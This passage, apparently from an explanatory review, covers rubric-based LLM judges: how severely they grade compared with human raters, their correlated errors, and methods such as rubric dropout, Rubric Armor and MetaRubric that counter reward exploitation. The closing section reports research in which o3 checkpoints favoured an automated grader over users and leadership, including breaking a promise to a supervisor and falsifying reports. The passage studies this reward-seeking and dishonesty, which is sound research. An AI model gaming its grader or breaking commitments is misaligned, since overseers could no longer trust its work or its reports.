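| LFQA, long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR, replies on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, replies in character | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The judges may share a reading of the criteria that people do not. But noisy labels would also lower the judges' agreement with them, and on four sets the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. The essays are the clearest case of a real difference, because the raters agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with them.

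Much of the difference on the essays is that the judges scored more severely than the human raters. The human labels put 36.3% of the scores in the top two of five levels. None of the five judges in the main comparison, two of them versions of Jev, put more than 4.2% there. Rounding explains part of the gap, since nearly half of the human labels fell midway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up.

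Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, was an exception. One version put 10.7% of the essay scores in the top two levels. Another exactly matched the human label 51.0% of the time, almost the same as a human rater's 51.4%. The five judges in the main comparison did so between 13.4% and 29.8% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain the Decider's success on the essays. That success shows that a model can get close to the raters' scale from the written criteria, though replacing Jev with the Decider did not change the overall pattern of agreement.

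They offer several explanations for the other judges' severity. Raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out, such as how good a learner's essay has to be for the top level. The models may apply the criteria too literally, avoid giving top marks, or share tendencies from similar training data. Disagreement among the raters could also contribute, and the data cannot separate these causes. It would be useful to give the same criteria to people not trained as raters. If they were as severe as the models, the missing conventions would be the likely cause.

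The judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the graded verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. A panel of three models, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, therefore gives less protection than three independent opinions would.

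### Criteria that raters merge

Disagreement with a label doesn't always mean the model misread the criterion. In HelpSteer2, raters scored assistants' replies separately for "correctness" and "helpfulness", but the two scores correlate at 0.94, so they share nearly 90% of their variance. Correct replies may have been the helpful ones, or raters may have formed one overall impression and used it for both scores.

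In either case, training on these labels does little to teach a model to separate correctness from usefulness. A judge that scored correctness alone would disagree with the labels whenever a reply was accurate but useless, which would lower its measured accuracy. As with taste and sweetness, the model would need examples where the two conflict, such as a correct answer to the wrong question.

LFQA has a similar problem. Its raters judged answers written by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A rule based only on which of the two wrote an answer matched 68.1% of the labels, while the model judges, which read the answers, matched between 65.0% and 71.6%. A judge could therefore do well on this set by recognising ChatGPT's style.

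### Changing the rubric to prevent exploitation

One remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion does not always earn a reward. All answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

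They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress on new questions. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse than dropping nothing, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

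The method slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5% without dropout and averaged 50.4% late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4% late in training. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a higher score than continuing to train with dropout. Most of these results come from a single run for each setting.

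To know when to stop training, a developer needs a signal other than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

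A related result suggests that the small model could already act on most of the written criteria. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 of the available reward from the panel, compared with 0.25 without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Training taught the model much less about what a good answer to a new question should contain than it could get from reading the rubric.

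Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. One rubric in *Rubric Dropout*, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, has several criteria about why the risk falls with age, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three overlapping criteria each have an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises that chance to 50%. In tests, this grouping improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

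No form of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria before training starts. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that still gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is serious. A third model then revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

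For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check for that error. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. The gain did not come from longer lists, since the number of criteria hardly grew.

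Training on the repaired rubrics also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all that adjust for length or style. This is some evidence that the improvement didn't come from the kind of padding Mahmoud and colleagues found. But models do all the checking, and a defect that the quality judge can't detect will stay in the rubric.

*MetaRubric* revises criteria while training is under way, using answers from the model itself. A loose criterion such as "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location", which a remark about regional differences no longer satisfies. The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases and keeps the original meaning. Fan and Yoon also replace the yes or no with three scores between 0 and 1:

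credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether there is evidence for it. Taking the minimum prevents a high satisfaction score from making up for missing content. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary rubric training, and scores on the hard part of HealthBench were about 2.5 to 3.2 higher. The method also separately rewards answers from which another model can recover key facts, so these gains don't show how much the clearer wording contributed.

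### Pleasing the grader

A model might also learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards rather than at the quality the criteria describe. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both aims lead to the same answers. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which describes a test that separates the two aims. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match. The test concerns automated graders of code, not rubrics, but a verifier is also an automated grader.

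There was already anecdotal evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. Such cases are hard to interpret, because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test.

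The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the model:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which say that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe only preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
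3. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used the first style.

The result is

gap = rate when the grader wants the style and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. These must conflict with the users' preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too, and follow the grader in order to serve them. The same method can set the grader's preferences against those of the developer, whom OpenAI's leadership represents in the documents.

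Højmark and colleagues first tried the test on models they had trained to please a known party. The test mostly identified that party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then tested four versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

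Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

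The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any of the invented documents, so reading them did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though its developer supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

The increase comes from one training run of one model family, and isn't direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Most of the tasks were short. Small differences between the documents could favour one party in any single measurement, but they can't easily explain a change between early and late versions of the model given the same documents.

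The test also works only if the words "grader" and "user" in the documents connect with distinctions the model itself uses. Højmark and colleagues expect them to, because it is useful for a model to represent who scores it and who it talks to, and they take their results as some evidence of a match. They also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could reshape a model's representations until ordinary documents no longer describe them well. A small gap might then mean that the model ignores its grader, or only that the documents didn't connect with its representation of a grader.
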